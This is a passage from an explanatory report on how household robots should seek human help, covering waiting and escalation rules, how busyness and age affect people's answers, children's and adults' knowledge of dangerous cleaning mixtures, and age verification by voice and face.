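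They used the ski-rental problem instead, a standard puzzle about whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how long they will be needed. The solution is to rent until the total rent equals the purchase price, then buy. Similarly, the robot waits for as long as a trip to fetch someone would take, then goes. If fetching takes three minutes and a person turns up after two, the robot has lost nothing by waiting. If nobody turns up, it leaves after three minutes and has help after six, twice as long as if it had gone immediately. However people behave, getting help never takes more than twice as long as it would have with the best choice.

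In a simulation with 28 offices, people came to the elevator every 5 minutes on one floor and every 10 on another. A robot that only waited there took an average of 5 minutes to find help on the first floor and 10 on the other. A second robot, which went straight to the offices, nearly always found help in less than 3 minutes. The planner's time was between the two, but it visited half as many offices as the second robot on the busier floor and 20% fewer on the quieter one.

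The trials with a real CoBot are harder to interpret. When the robot only waited for help, it completed 66 trips between floors with an average wait of one minute, because curious people were following it around. By the time Rosenthal and Veloso tested the planner, the novelty had worn off, and the robot waited 190 seconds on average before it left to find someone. They present this as an improvement on the 5 to 10 minutes expected from waiting alone, but the 190 seconds don't include the trip to an office. The fading curiosity is probably the more useful finding for homes. A family that has just unpacked a robot will respond quickly when it asks for help, and if the robot estimates availability from those first weeks, it will overestimate how available the family is later.

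The ski-rental rule carries over well to homes, since it requires no assumptions about how people behave. If fetching an adult from the study takes 40 seconds, the robot should first wait about 40 seconds for help in the kitchen. However, a house has far fewer rooms to try than an office corridor, and a wheeled robot can't climb the stairs to some of them. Once it has tried every room it can reach, it has to contact someone by phone.

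### How long to wait for a phone

The ski-rental rule is meant for a robot that has no information about when help will come. A robot that has sent alerts to the same phone for months has a record of how long each reply took, and can use it to choose a limit.

Suppose one adult answers 40% of the robot's alerts within two minutes, 50% within ten minutes and 55% within an hour, and never answers the rest. These numbers are invented, but many people probably show the same pattern, in which most of their replies come quickly and a few come much later. After two minutes, 60% of alerts are unanswered. The adult answers only another 10% of all alerts in the next eight minutes, so the chance of a reply in that time is 10/60, or 17%. After ten minutes without a reply, the chance of one in the next fifty minutes is 5/50, or 10%.

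It is sensible for the robot to ask somebody else after two minutes. This adult's availability is 0.4 with a two-minute limit and 0.5 with a ten-minute limit, so the robot can raise a helper's availability by waiting longer. The extra wait does little harm when the only consequence is a dirty floor.

The record should also be split by time of day. An adult who teaches until three may answer no requests before then and nearly all of them afterwards, so a whole-day average would be wrong for both periods.

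### An escalation sequence

The robot can leave its question open on one person's phone while it asks someone else, and use whichever answer comes first. The table applies this to the bucket and to a more urgent problem, water leaking under the sink. The time limits are illustrative.

| Step | Unknown liquid in the bucket | Water leaking under the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Make the situation safe | Cap the bleach and move it away from the bucket | Put a bowl under the leak |
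| Call out in the house | 1 minute | 15 seconds |
| Alert the adult who ordered the mopping | 2 minutes | Ring all adults at once, for 1 minute |
| Alert the other adult | 2 minutes | Already ringing |
| Alert a remote operator | Skip | At the same time as the adults |
| Fallback action | Put the bleach away, leave the floor and send a note | Keep emptying the bowl and ring again every few minutes |

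The robot makes the situation safe before it asks anyone, because it may wait a long time for an answer. Once the bleach is capped and out of the way, the robot can ask one person at a time because waiting does little harm. The leak does more damage every minute, so the robot asks several people at once, even though this interrupts more of them.

The remote operator isn't on the bucket's list because, with the figures used earlier, asking the operator wasn't worthwhile. An operator who responds within seconds but can't identify the liquid only adds delay. The operator may be able to help with the leak, though, by steering the robot's arm to the valve.

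If two adults each answer 40% of alerts within two minutes, and their responses are independent, the chance that at least one answers in time is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. The robot therefore takes its fallback action in 36% of cases when the house is empty. The true share may be higher because both adults may be unavailable for the same reason, such as attending a wedding with their phones on silent. A fallback used this often has to be acceptable to the household, as putting the bleach away is.

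### When the answer comes late

The adult who ordered the mopping sees the robot's alert two hours later and replies, "It's just water, go ahead." By then, someone may have come home and added descaler to the bucket. The reply was correct when the bucket was photographed, but it may be wrong by the time the robot pours anything in.

How long an answer stays good depends on how likely it is that something has changed. With the figures used earlier for a reliable adult, the word "safe" left a 1.3% probability of danger, and pouring was the better choice as long as that probability stayed below 1/21, or about 4.8%. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each hour that someone changes the contents unseen, and that a changed bucket is dangerous with the original probability of 0.2. If q is the probability that somebody has changed it, the robot can pour while

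(1 − q) × 0.013 + q × 0.2 < 0.048

This holds while q is below about 0.19, which it reaches just under two hours after the robot takes the picture, regardless of when the reply arrives. If the robot keeps the bucket in view the whole time and nobody touches it, q stays near zero and the answer doesn't go out of date. The robot loses this advantage if it leaves to vacuum the bedroom.

For a late reply to be useful, the alert has to contain more than the question. It should include:

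- the photograph, with the time at which the robot took it;
- what the robot has done since, for example "I have capped the bleach and left the bucket where it was";
- any answers that other people have already given;
- the time at which the robot will stop waiting, and what it will do then.

The robot should update the alert as these things change, so that an adult who opens it at four o'clock doesn't see the situation as it was at two. Once someone settles the question, the alert should close on every phone. Otherwise the next person to unlock theirs may answer a question about a bucket that someone has already emptied.

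Before acting on a late answer, the robot has to match it to the right request and check whether the scene has changed. A fact such as "I filled it from the tap at nine" is still true in the evening and helps explain what is in the bucket, but a permission may no longer apply if anything has changed, so the robot should then ask again. If two people have given conflicting answers, the robot should leave the bleach in the cupboard until they have talked to each other.

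### People who are there but busy

People who are at home are often busy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that American adults who live with a child under 13 spend an average of 5.1 hours a day looking after a child while doing something else. Others at home are working. A robot in such a house will often find an adult quickly but still get no help.

Nanavati and colleagues measured how much being busy affects whether people help a robot. They built an online game in which each player was an IT administrator who walked around a virtual 31-room office doing maintenance tasks, most of them timed. Players who started a task late lost points. A mail robot, which the players believed was new to the building, crossed their path during 20 of their 28 tasks. It either passed by or asked them to lead it to a room. A player could lead the robot there, click "Can't Help" or ignore it.

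The 140 players received 1,260 requests. They helped accurately in 29.3% of cases, clicked "can't help" in 21.3% and ignored the robot in 45.3%. In the remaining 4.1% they led it to the wrong place or agreed by mistake.

Nanavati and colleagues then fitted the logistic model described earlier, in which the probability of help is 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). With the fitted values,

f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ

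Busyness, b, is the shortest time in which the player could reach the next task divided by the time available. It was 0 in free time, 1/7 when the player had barely enough time to help and still finish, and 1/3 when there was barely enough time for the task alone. The frequency of asking, ρ, is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help. Personal helpfulness, h, is 0 for an average player. For that player, the formula gives these probabilities of help:

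| | Robot asked in 1 of the last 5 encounters | Robot asked in all 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free time | 49% | 49% |
| Barely time to help | 24% | 11% |
| Barely time for the task alone | 7% | 1% |

Frequent requests did not put people off when they had time to spare. The busier they were, the more the robot's previous requests reduced their willingness to help. The formula multiplies frequency (ρ) by busyness (b), so frequency has no effect when b is zero.

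Helpfulness varied even more between people than between these situations. In the model, h is normally distributed with a variance of 5.89, or a standard deviation of about 2.4. In the middle row of the table, where the robot has asked for help in two of the last five encounters, a player one standard deviation above average helps with a probability of 74%, and a player one standard deviation below average helps with a probability of 2%. Some players helped only in their free time, while others risked being late to help the robot. One player felt that the robot should ask the employees responsible for it, and another felt sorry for it because "We've all been the new girl once."

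The full model predicted 78% of responses correctly for players it had not seen before. It predicted 70% using only busyness and frequency, and 71% using only personal helpfulness. Always predicting "no help" would have been right about 69% of the time, so the improvement is modest.

The improvement was still large enough to change how well the robot did. In the planning test mentioned earlier, the robot earned 1 point for reaching the right room and lost 0.2 points for each request. It began by assuming that each player was about as helpful as average, and revised the estimate after every response. Nanavati and colleagues made the estimate change slowly so that the robot would not decide someone was unhelpful after a single refusal that might have had another cause.

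With the full model, the robot earned 2.7 points on average, compared with 1.9 when it considered only the situation and 1.8 when it considered only the person. It asked for help less often (7.8 times, compared with 9.6 and 10.4) but received slightly more of it. Players noticed the difference, and one wrote that the robot stopped them "at more appropriate times like when I was on a break".

The exact percentages are unlikely to hold in a home. The players were paid strangers in a simulated office, the robot's work had nothing to do with theirs, and stopping to help could lose them points. A resident would probably help more often because they want the floor clean. The game also gave the robot an exact value for busyness. In a house, the robot would have to estimate it from signs such as a calendar entry, a closed door or the sound of conversation. In early simulations with uncertain values,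 the full model still performed best, but the results were noisier.

The pattern in the table is more likely to carry over than the exact percentages. If the robot waits until a rushed person is free, an average person's chance of helping rises from 7% to 49%, a larger gain than the robot could get by asking again or asking louder. The robot can wait until a call is over to ask for help with the bucket, but it should interrupt if a request is urgent.

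But a robot can be so careful not to disturb people that few of them notice it needs help. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed a robot resembling a delivery robot on public walkways and had it get stuck in front of ambiguous obstacles. Instead of speaking, it flipped open a pair of lenses, and passers-by who bent down to look could read what it was unsure about and tell it what to do. Most walked past without paying it much attention, and a waving flag did not significantly increase that attention. Residents should respond more often, since passers-by have no obligation to a delivery robot, but somebody cooking dinner may well miss a small light on a robot in the corner of the kitchen.

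### Silence, refusal and careless answers

When a busy person clicks "can't help", the robot can move on at once instead of waiting out the time limit. In the virtual office, people refused only about a third of the requests that brought no help and ignored nearly all the rest. A household robot could raise the share of refusals by putting "not now" and "ask me in an hour" buttons on every alert.

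A careless answer can be worse than no answer. In the bucket example, an adult with an accuracy of 0.95 who said "safe" gave the robot good reason to pour. Suppose the same adult glances at the phone during a meeting and has an accuracy of only 0.8, and the robot doesn't know this. The robot will pour into a dangerous liquid with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and stop needlessly with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The expected loss is 0.04 × 100 + 0.16 × 5 = 4.8, and asking adds 1, for a total of 5.8. If the adult had ignored the alert, the robot would have left the bleach alone, with an expected loss of 4.

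Experiments on asking for help have mostly measured whether people answer, rather than whether distraction really makes their answers that much less accurate. Nanavati and colleagues saw so little inaccurate help that they counted it together with no help. Their players also had little chance to make mistakes, because they only had to lead the robot to a known room. The outdoor trial with the four-legged Spot robot, described earlier, had no undistracted group for comparison because every operator had a second task in every session.

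Until a robot has better evidence, it can make careless answers harder to give. Open questions help here too. A distracted adult can't answer "What is in the bucket, and how do you know?" with one tap, and the reply shows how much thought they gave it. "Water, I filled it this morning" is a more useful answer than "should be fine". The robot can also record how long a person takes to answer. If "yes" arrives one second after the alert, nobody has looked at the photograph, and the robot should treat the reply as no answer.

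### When everyone gets the same alert

A robot that needs an answer quickly might send its question to the whole household. Similarly, a CoBot that found nobody nearby e-mailed the entire office, according to MIT Technology Review's *Next generation robot needs your help*. If two adults each answer half of all alerts, independently of one another, asking both raises the chance of an answer from 50% to 75%.

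When a robot alerts two adults, each may see that the other has the alert too, and leave it to them. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It is one explanation for the bystander effect, in which a person is less likely to help when others who could help are present. If sharing the alert lowers each adult's chance of answering from 50% to 25%, the chance that anyone answers is 1 − 0.75 × 0.75, or 44%, which is lower than the 50% chance if the robot had asked only one of them.

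This can happen even when everyone wants the problem solved. In a game known as the volunteer's dilemma, each of n people gains v if at least one of them answers, and whoever answers pays a cost c, which is smaller than v. Someone alone will always answer. In a group where everyone behaves alike, each person must be indifferent between answering, which gives v − c, and staying silent, which gives v if another person answers. Let x be the probability that any one person stays silent. Then

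v − c = v(1 − xⁿ⁻¹), so xⁿ⁻¹ = c/v

The probability that nobody answers is xⁿ, and it rises with each additional person. If the effort of answering is a quarter of the answer's value, the probability is 6% with two people, 13% with three and 16% with four.

The game assumes that people can't see what the others are doing, which is true of adults at separate workplaces but not of a family at the kitchen table, where someone can say "I'll go". It is still an open question how strong the effect is when a robot asks for help at home. Nanavati and colleagues had only one person in their virtual office at a time, and they note that a version for several people might have to account for the bystander effect.

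The robot can avoid most of the problem by asking one person by name and telling the others whom it has asked. When it has to alert everyone, as with the leak, each phone can show whether someone has responded. A second adult who sees "Ben is on his way" then knows not to leave work, and if nobody has responded, everyone can see that the job still needs doing. Families also divide up such jobs by habit, so everyone may leave the alert to the parent who always deals with the robot, even when that parent is on a plane.

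## When a child answers

If a robot calls for help on a weekday afternoon while the adults are out or on a call, a child may well be the first to reply. School usually ends before office hours do, and children tend to like robots. For *Designing Robots for Families*, Xu, Michaelis and colleagues (2026) lent eight families a wheeled robot for about four days to give reminders, and one child said it "already is a member of the family".

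### How readily children help

For *Would Children Help a Robot in Need?*, Beran, Ramirez-Serrano and colleagues (2010) set up a robot arm with a foam head at a science centre, where children aged about 5 to 16 watched it stack blocks. The arm dropped the third block, searched for it for 25 seconds and kept turning its face towards the child, but never spoke. An adult had told each group of children something different beforehand.

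| What the adult said | Children who helped |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% (9 of 32) |
| A friendly introduction to "my robot" | 53% (17 of 32) |
| The introduction, and that it was OK to help | 69% (25 of 36) |
| The introduction, and that the stacking was important | 66% (21 of 32) |
| The introduction, and a threat to unplug the robot if it dropped another block | 30% (6 of 20) |

The introduction raised the share of children who helped by a statistically significant amount. Permission raised it further, but in groups this small the extra increase could be chance. Older children were no more likely to help than younger ones. Beran and colleagues counted any touch of the block as help, even a tap. When the experimenter asked the children for their reasons, 28 said they hadn't known they could help. So what a parent says about a new robot will probably affect how often a child helps it. Beran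 and colleagues did not test whether children obey an adult who tells them not to help.

Much younger children help too. Martin, Perry and colleagues (2020) had a small humanoid robot play a xylophone, drop the stick and reach for it unsuccessfully, and 70% of the three-year-olds who saw this handed the stick back. A follow-up, *Young Children’s Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot* (2020), reports that 40 of 82 three-year-olds did so, on average 7 seconds after the stick fell. It made no significant difference whether the robot seemed to act on its own or had a friendly voice. The robot said "My stick!" only after 20 seconds, well after the average helper had acted.

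So a robot can ask a small child for help without intending to. If it stands still over a bucket, holding an open bottle of bleach, a three-year-old may think it needs somebody to take the bottle. Most children walk well by 14 months, according to *Risk factors for unintentional poisoning in children aged 1–3 years*, but their ability to remember safety rules develops later. This is another reason for the robot to cap the bleach and put it out of reach first.

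When a robot asks aloud for help, nearly every child tries to give it. In *Can You Help Me?* (Flanagan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 100 children aged 6 to 10 played a game in which the child and a robot each searched a grid of squares for hidden gold. Every two minutes the robot announced that its camera had failed or that it didn't know which square to pick. It then asked some of the children for help. Of these, 92% gave advice about the game at least once if the robot sounded upset, and 100% did if it sounded neutral. But the children couldn't see the gold either, so advice such as "Pick D1" was a guess, helped at best by a number on the screen that hinted at the distance.

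These tasks were harmless and took place in settings that adults had arranged, so the exact rates won't apply in a kitchen. The rates still support the earlier assumption that a child at home has high availability.

### What children know about dangerous products

A child's willingness to answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *Children's recognition of dangerous household products* (2014) describes three experiments in which children between about one and a half and four and a half years old often took poisonous products for safe ones. The University of Virginia's *Got Preschoolers?* (2025), a leaflet for parents, warns that preschoolers can't reliably tell safe from dangerous "even with coaching".

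Small children judge whether a substance is dangerous partly by its packaging and smell. In the 2014 experiments, black bottles, opaque containers and pictures of insects seemed to help them recognise danger. In *Childhood poisonings*, a study of 108 preschoolers, children were more likely to class a household chemical as drinkable if it smelled of fruit than if it smelled of chlorine. The liquid in the bucket is no longer in its labelled bottle, and a lemon-scented descaler would smell harmless.

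Schoolchildren know more about dangerous substances. In *Children's perceptions of dangerous substances*, Pfeffer and Wilson (2004) showed 59 children aged 6 to 11 photographs of a child coming across alcohol, a syringe, medicine, glue and household bleach. At least three-quarters of each age group recognised all five. Awareness of the danger differed with age for alcohol, glue and medicine, but not for bleach. The older children tended to underestimate the harm of taking medicine by themselves, so judgment does not improve steadily with age for every hazard.

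Recognising bleach in a photograph is still much easier than recognising an unlabelled liquid, and the robot already knows which bottle holds the bleach. None of these studies measured how well children identify what is in a bucket, so the 0.7 accuracy used earlier for a child remains a guess.

Adults don't always know more than children about chemical hazards. *Children and Parents' Awareness Regarding Potential Hazards* (Tsitsimpikou, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 340 Greek children aged 11 and over and 235 parents. A third of the children believed the chemical products they used posed no risk to health or the environment, and so did 47% of the parents. The survey had a low response rate and asked about beliefs, not about particular liquids, but it suggests that knowledge alone is a weak reason for reserving decisions for adults. Responsibility is a better reason, because the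 parents have to deal with the consequences if the robot fills the kitchen with gas, and a child shouldn't be blamed for having said yes.

### When a child repeats the robot's guess

Children may also repeat a robot's answer back to it. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) adapted a classic experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch. In Asch's experiment, several people secretly working with the experimenter all give the same wrong answer about which of three lines is as long as another line, and then the participant answers. The 2018 study replaced these people with three small humanoid robots, which answered wrongly in 12 of 18 rounds.

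In the 12 rounds where the robots were wrong, the 22 children aged 7 to 9 who sat with them did worse than 21 children who did the task alone. They did no worse in the six rounds where the robots were right, so the robots hadn't simply distracted them. Of the children's wrong answers in the 12 rounds, 74% matched the robots' answer, whereas random mistakes would have matched about half the time. Adults gave in to a group of people but not to the robots.

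A household usually has one robot, and a child may feel less pressure from one than from three that agree. But the children could see the right answer on the screen, and a child who doesn't know what is in the bucket has more reason to go along with the robot. Another reason for concern is that children in Flanagan and colleagues' study trusted the robot more when it had asked for their help (2.72 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.43).

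This makes leading questions dangerous. Suppose a twelve-year-old can tell harmless from dangerous liquids 90% of the time, which is above the accuracy threshold worked out earlier. This example sets aside, for now, whether a child's word should be enough. The robot asks, "What is in the bucket?" If the child's answer amounts to "safe", the probability of danger falls from 20% to 2.7%, and the robot pours. Its expected loss is 2.4, compared with 4 for leaving the bleach alone.

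Now suppose the robot asks, "This looks like water, doesn't it?", and the child simply agrees half the time. The child then says yes to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95% of harmless liquids and to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of dangerous ones. After a yes, the probability of danger is

0.2 × 0.55 / (0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 12.6%

Pouring is the better choice only when the probability of danger is below 4.8%, so the robot should stop. But if its software still assumes the answer has an accuracy of 0.9, it will calculate a probability of 2.7% and pour. The expected loss is then 11.2, nearly three times the loss from asking nobody. If the child always agreed, a yes would leave the probability of danger at the original 20%, because the child would only be repeating the robot's guess.

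To avoid this, the robot should not share its guess until the child has answered. It can also ask "How do you know?", as suggested earlier for distracted adults. "I saw Dad fill it" adds information, while "because you said so" shows that the first answer was worthless.

### Working out who spoke

To treat children's answers differently, the robot has to recognize when a child is answering. It could compare the voice with recordings of each resident. Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, measured how well this works for different ages. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system is set to reject the right person as often as it accepts the wrong one.

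| System | Kindergarten | Grade 10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adults | 30.7% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Retrained on children | 8.9% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| Both combined | 8.9% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

These tests were run separately for each age group, so the figures for children mostly show how hard it would be to tell siblings apart. For permission to pour, telling children from adults matters more. The combined system's component for this correctly classified 99.6% of the children's recordings and 95.0% of the adults'. These results are encouraging, but the adults' speech came from YouTube and the children's from scripted recordings, so the component may partly have learned to tell the two kinds of recording apart.

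A family would also have to re-record the children as their voices change with age. *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (Shetty, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this change as one of the main challenges. The paper's improved training reduced errors by 19% when the recordings were a year apart, but by only 6% when they were three years apart.

A robot that runs on a general-purpose AI model might instead use the model to estimate the speaker's age from their voice. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of three models on recordings of children aged 5 to 11. Depending on the model and the recording, 2.5% to 42.5% of the estimates placed the child over 13, and every model placed some children over 18. All three models did worse with shorter recordings. GPT-4o Audio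 Preview, which OpenAI has since retired, had the lowest error rate with 30 seconds of speech and the highest with 6. Newer models may do better, but a child who calls "yes, go ahead" will still give them only about one second of speech.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse, and a child who wants the robot to carry on can say "yes" again. With background noise, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged a child to be over 13 in only 6.1% of its answers. But Stewart and colleagues asked it about each child 27 times, and it judged 68% of the children to be over 13 at least once.

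Two rules reduce these errors. The first is to accept a speaker as older only if the model estimates an age of at least 13 and also answers "yes" when asked whether the speaker is over 13. This brought the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and recording type, although with one model 24% of the children still passed at least once in repeated attempts. The second is to count a missing answer as "child". With GPT-4o Audio Preview and the short recordings, children passed in 15% of all attempts under this rule, compared with 80% when a missing answer counted as "adult".

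A robot can also use faces to judge whether a child has answered. In Xu and colleagues' trial, the robot used a camera and an AI model to find the right person, and it once gave a daughter a reminder meant for her mother. Dedicated software estimates age more reliably, and the US standards institute NIST runs an ongoing test of such programs. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reports that in October 2024 one program misjudged the ages of 13- to 16-year-olds by an average of 1.88 years and had a false positive rate of 8.3% for children aged 8 to 12. NIST's "Challenge 25" test sets the threshold at an apparent age of 25 to allow for error. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest false positive rate on that test in May 2025 was 1.7%. This margin would suit most families,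 because the parents of school-age children are usually well over 25.

Even a low error rate in telling children from adults is falsely reassuring when a child is home alone, because every speaker the robot accepts as an adult is then a child. This is also when the robot is most likely to depend on a child. Storing children's faces and voices also raises privacy questions.

For a dangerous action, it is simpler not to rely on the voice or face. The robot can send the question to an adult's phone and accept permission only through an app the adult has unlocked. This prevents a child from giving permission by voice, though a child who knows the passcode can still get around it. Stewart and colleagues mention a Californian law that lets online businesses either estimate their users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. A home robot can do the latter by treating every spoken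 answer as a child's until an adult confirms it.

### What a child may decide

Many requests for help are safe for a child to answer, and a robot that ignored children would miss useful information. Requests that a child can answer could be separated from the rest as follows.

| Request or instruction | Whose answer counts |
|---|---|
| "Where does this toy go?" | Anyone, and preferably the toy's owner |
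| "Who filled this bucket?" | Anyone, as a lead to check |
| "Stop!" | Anyone, immediately |
| "May I pour the bleach?" | An adult resident, through the app |
| "May I carry on after the stop?" | An adult resident, if the task is dangerous |

In the kitchen, the robot first puts the bleach away. Then it says, "Please stay where you are. Do you know who filled this bucket?" If the child answers, "Mum did, before she left", the robot can ring her. If the child mentions an empty purple bottle on the worktop, the robot can go and read the label itself.

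The robot must not send the child to look into the bucket, smell the liquid or fetch the bottle. Cleaning products that contain bleach or ammonia can harm a child who inhales them or gets them on the skin, according to *Caregivers’ knowledge, attitudes, and practices regarding household product safety and poisoning prevention*. The robot also should not pour because a child says "yes, it's fine." After the mother has given her own answer, the robot can tell her what the child said.

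Children sometimes have their own reasons for the answer they give. A child who has tipped something into the bucket may prefer to call it water. In one family studied by Xu and colleagues, a boy spent most of his screen time upstairs, possibly to escape the robot's reminders about time limits. Another child explained that the robot's reminders had little effect "unless it tells my parents", and Xu and colleagues suggest involving parents to make the reminders more effective. But children who expect the robot to report them may stop telling it things.

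A warning deserves different treatment from permission, because a needless stop costs so much less than a wrong pour. Suppose the robot has good evidence that the liquid is water and puts the probability of danger at only 3%. It is about to pour when a child with an accuracy of 0.7 says that the liquid is dangerous. The probability of danger rises to

0.03 × 0.7 / (0.03 × 0.7 + 0.97 × 0.3) = 6.7%

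This is above the 4.8% limit, so the robot should stop. The same child's "safe" was no use in the earlier example, where the danger was 20%. A shout may also refer to something the robot hasn't noticed, such as a toddler behind it.

Some children will shout "stop" for fun. The robot can tell the adults how often this happens, and they can deal with it like any other prank. The robot should not learn to ignore the child, because a real warning may sound just like the false ones. It also has to stop safely. If it is holding an open bottle, it has to set the bottle upright and cap it before going still.

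### Visitors and adults with dementia

Some adults also lack the knowledge or authority to answer a request. A visiting grandmother will pass any age check, but she may not know where the family keeps its descaler. A babysitter may have authority over bedtime but not chemicals. Residents can use the app to give a visitor specific permissions that end on a set date.

An adult with dementia may own the house and have the right to decide what happens in it, yet not remember filling the bucket an hour ago. The robot can't judge what the person remembers by recognising their face, and their memory may vary from day to day. It should keep asking the person about meals, clothes and the order of the chores, because taking those choices away would be disrespectful and would make nobody safer. For the few actions that could cause serious harm, the person and their family can agree in advance that the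 robot will also ask somebody else, but the robot should stop whenever anyone tells it to.

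## When adults know no more than the robot

An adult resident can authorize the robot to pour the bleach, but may not know what bleach does to the liquid in the bucket. Earlier examples used an accuracy of 0.95 for a reliable adult. Surveys of what adults know about cleaning products suggest this is too high for some questions.

### What adults know about household hazards

In May 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used an online survey of 502 American adults to study how safely people cleaned their homes. *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention* (Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues, 2020) reports that 58% knew not to mix bleach with ammonia, and only 35% knew not to mix it with vinegar, an acid many people use as a descaler. Yet 82% agreed that they knew how to clean their home safely.

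A further analysis, *Safe Use and Storage of Cleaners, Disinfectants, and Hand Sanitizers* (Gharpure, Miller and colleagues, 2020), scored each person on nine safety rules. The median score was 5.17. Even people who said they knew how to clean safely had a median of only 5.44, missing more than a third of the rules. People aged 25 to 34 scored 3.36, and those aged 55 to 64 scored 6.10. College graduates did no better than people who had only finished high school. Of the 88 respondents who had recently made their own cleaning solution, only 54% said they had labelled it, so the others may have left containers much like the robot's bucket.

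The survey asked people to tick every statement they had "heard is true", so an empty box may reflect haste rather than ignorance. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (Litman, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the CDC's questions about cleaning habits and added checks for careless answers. In the two samples, 23% and 33% of respondents failed the checks, and 5.8% of the first sample claimed to have had a fatal heart attack. Careless respondents accounted for the CDC's finding that 4% of Americans had drunk or gargled diluted bleach.

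Litman and colleagues did not retest the questions about mixing, but their figures allow a rough correction. If a third of the CDC's respondents were careless and none of them ticked the vinegar statement, the share of attentive respondents who ticked it would be 0.35 / 0.67, or 52%. Even on this generous assumption, about half of attentive adults did not report knowing the rule.

*Evaluation of public awareness and performance toward the safe use of household disinfectants-cleaners* (Alwan, Almazrouei and colleagues, 2023) reported that 26% of 750 residents of the Emirate of Abu Dhabi agreed with the statement "bleach should be mixed with vinegar". Agreeing with a false statement is stronger evidence of ignorance than leaving a box empty. But a fifth of the respondents also said they had drunk or gargled a household cleaner, which suggests that many may have answered carelessly.

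The newest figures come from *Caregivers’ knowledge, attitudes, and practices regarding household product safety and poisoning prevention*, a survey of 1,917 people looking after children in Saudi Arabia in 2024 and 2025. Of these caregivers, 86% considered bleach very harmful to a child who swallows it, but only 45% identified a toilet cleaner containing hydrochloric acid as corrosive. The cleaner would also give off chlorine gas if the robot mixed it with bleach.

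Accidents with these gases are common. *Trends in chlorine and chloramine gas exposures* (2024) reports that US poison centres recorded 8,385 exposures in 2015 and 13,503 in 2022. Mixing cleaners is only one cause, but 85% of the exposures over those years happened at home. Most were mild, though 26 people died.

Knowledge of other hazards is just as uneven. In a survey of 2,000 British adults for Aviva's *Fire Safety in the Home*, more than three-quarters knew not to throw water on a pan fire, but only half knew not to plug a kettle and a toaster into the same extension lead. According to ULSE's *2025 Holiday Safety Guide*, half of Americans say they know nothing about lithium-ion batteries.

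People can also be wrong about their own homes. SDM's *Nearly All US Households Have Smoke Alarms but CO Alarm Awareness Lags* describes a survey by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission in which households tested their alarms. About 16% of those who believed all their alarms worked found at least one problem, such as a dead battery.

### Ask for the fact and leave the chemistry to the robot

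To answer "May I pour the bleach?", an adult has to know what is in the bucket and whether it reacts with bleach. Suppose it holds vinegar. The adult remembers this with probability 0.95 and knows not to mix vinegar with bleach with probability 0.52, the generous figure above. If the adult says yes unless they know both, they correctly refuse only 49% of the time (0.95 × 0.52).

If the robot asks "What is in the bucket?", the adult answers correctly 95% of the time. The robot can then look up vinegar in a stored list of things that must not be mixed with bleach. The adult supplies information that only a resident is likely to have, and doesn't need to know which chemicals are dangerous to mix.

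### People and AI models inspecting the same homes

The robot may be worse than the adult at noticing a hazard. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares how well AI models and a person identify hazards while moving around a simulated home. The F1 score combines precision (the share of reported hazards that are real) with recall (the share of real hazards reported). The best model scored 34.7% and the human inspector 98.0%.

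The models' precision was much higher than their recall. F1 lies between the two, so the best model must have found fewer than 35% of the hazards. Models have improved quickly since the benchmark appeared, so the gap may now be smaller. The person was looking for hazards on purpose, and a resident who glances at a phone would do worse. *TSHA* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, criticises this one and others for covering only a few predefined types of hazard.

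*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) starts from the premise that robot models, too, can recognise a hazard and still fail to avoid it while working. It describes 91 dangerous household scenes for testing robots.

These studies don't compare people and models directly on the CDC's chemistry questions. But together with the surveys, they suggest having the adult look around the room and the robot check the list of mixtures.

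### Three reasons for a wrong answer

An adult may wrongly say "go ahead" because they lack knowledge, don't see what the robot sees, or have misunderstood the request, and each problem needs a different remedy.

| What went wrong | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | "It's only vinegar, so go ahead" | The robot checks vinegar against its list and explains the danger |
| Missing view | An adult at work remembers filling the bucket with water, but can't see the empty bottle now beside it | The robot sends a photograph and points out the bottle |
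| Misunderstood request | The adult thinks the robot is asking whether it may use up the last of the bleach | The robot says which liquid it would pour, and where |

A photograph can help an adult who has the wrong bucket in mind, but someone who doesn't know the chemistry needs an explanation of chlorine gas. The robot can often tell which problem it faces by asking the adult for a reason. If the adult answers, "I filled it at nine," they are relying on memory, and the robot can reply that the bottle appeared after nine.

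A request can also include facts that the adult would otherwise have to ask for. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), 100 people watched videos and read reports of household robots at work, then wrote 1,893 questions they would want to ask. People with little experience of robots asked more often about simple facts, such as what the robot had done or the state of the room. The questions participants rated most important were about how the robot would handle difficult situations and make sure its actions were correct. An adult who receives an alert about the bucket will probably want to know the same things.

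### The same request to informed and uninformed people

*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a request's success depends on what the listener already knows. The experiment, LD-HRI, is an online game with 240 participants. One player sees what a robot needs and writes a single request. Another player, the listener, reads it and tries to help by driving the robot, connecting two of its parts, fetching an object, or finding the right room and making a repair there. The listener can't ask questions. Only informed listeners see the relevant labels or controls.

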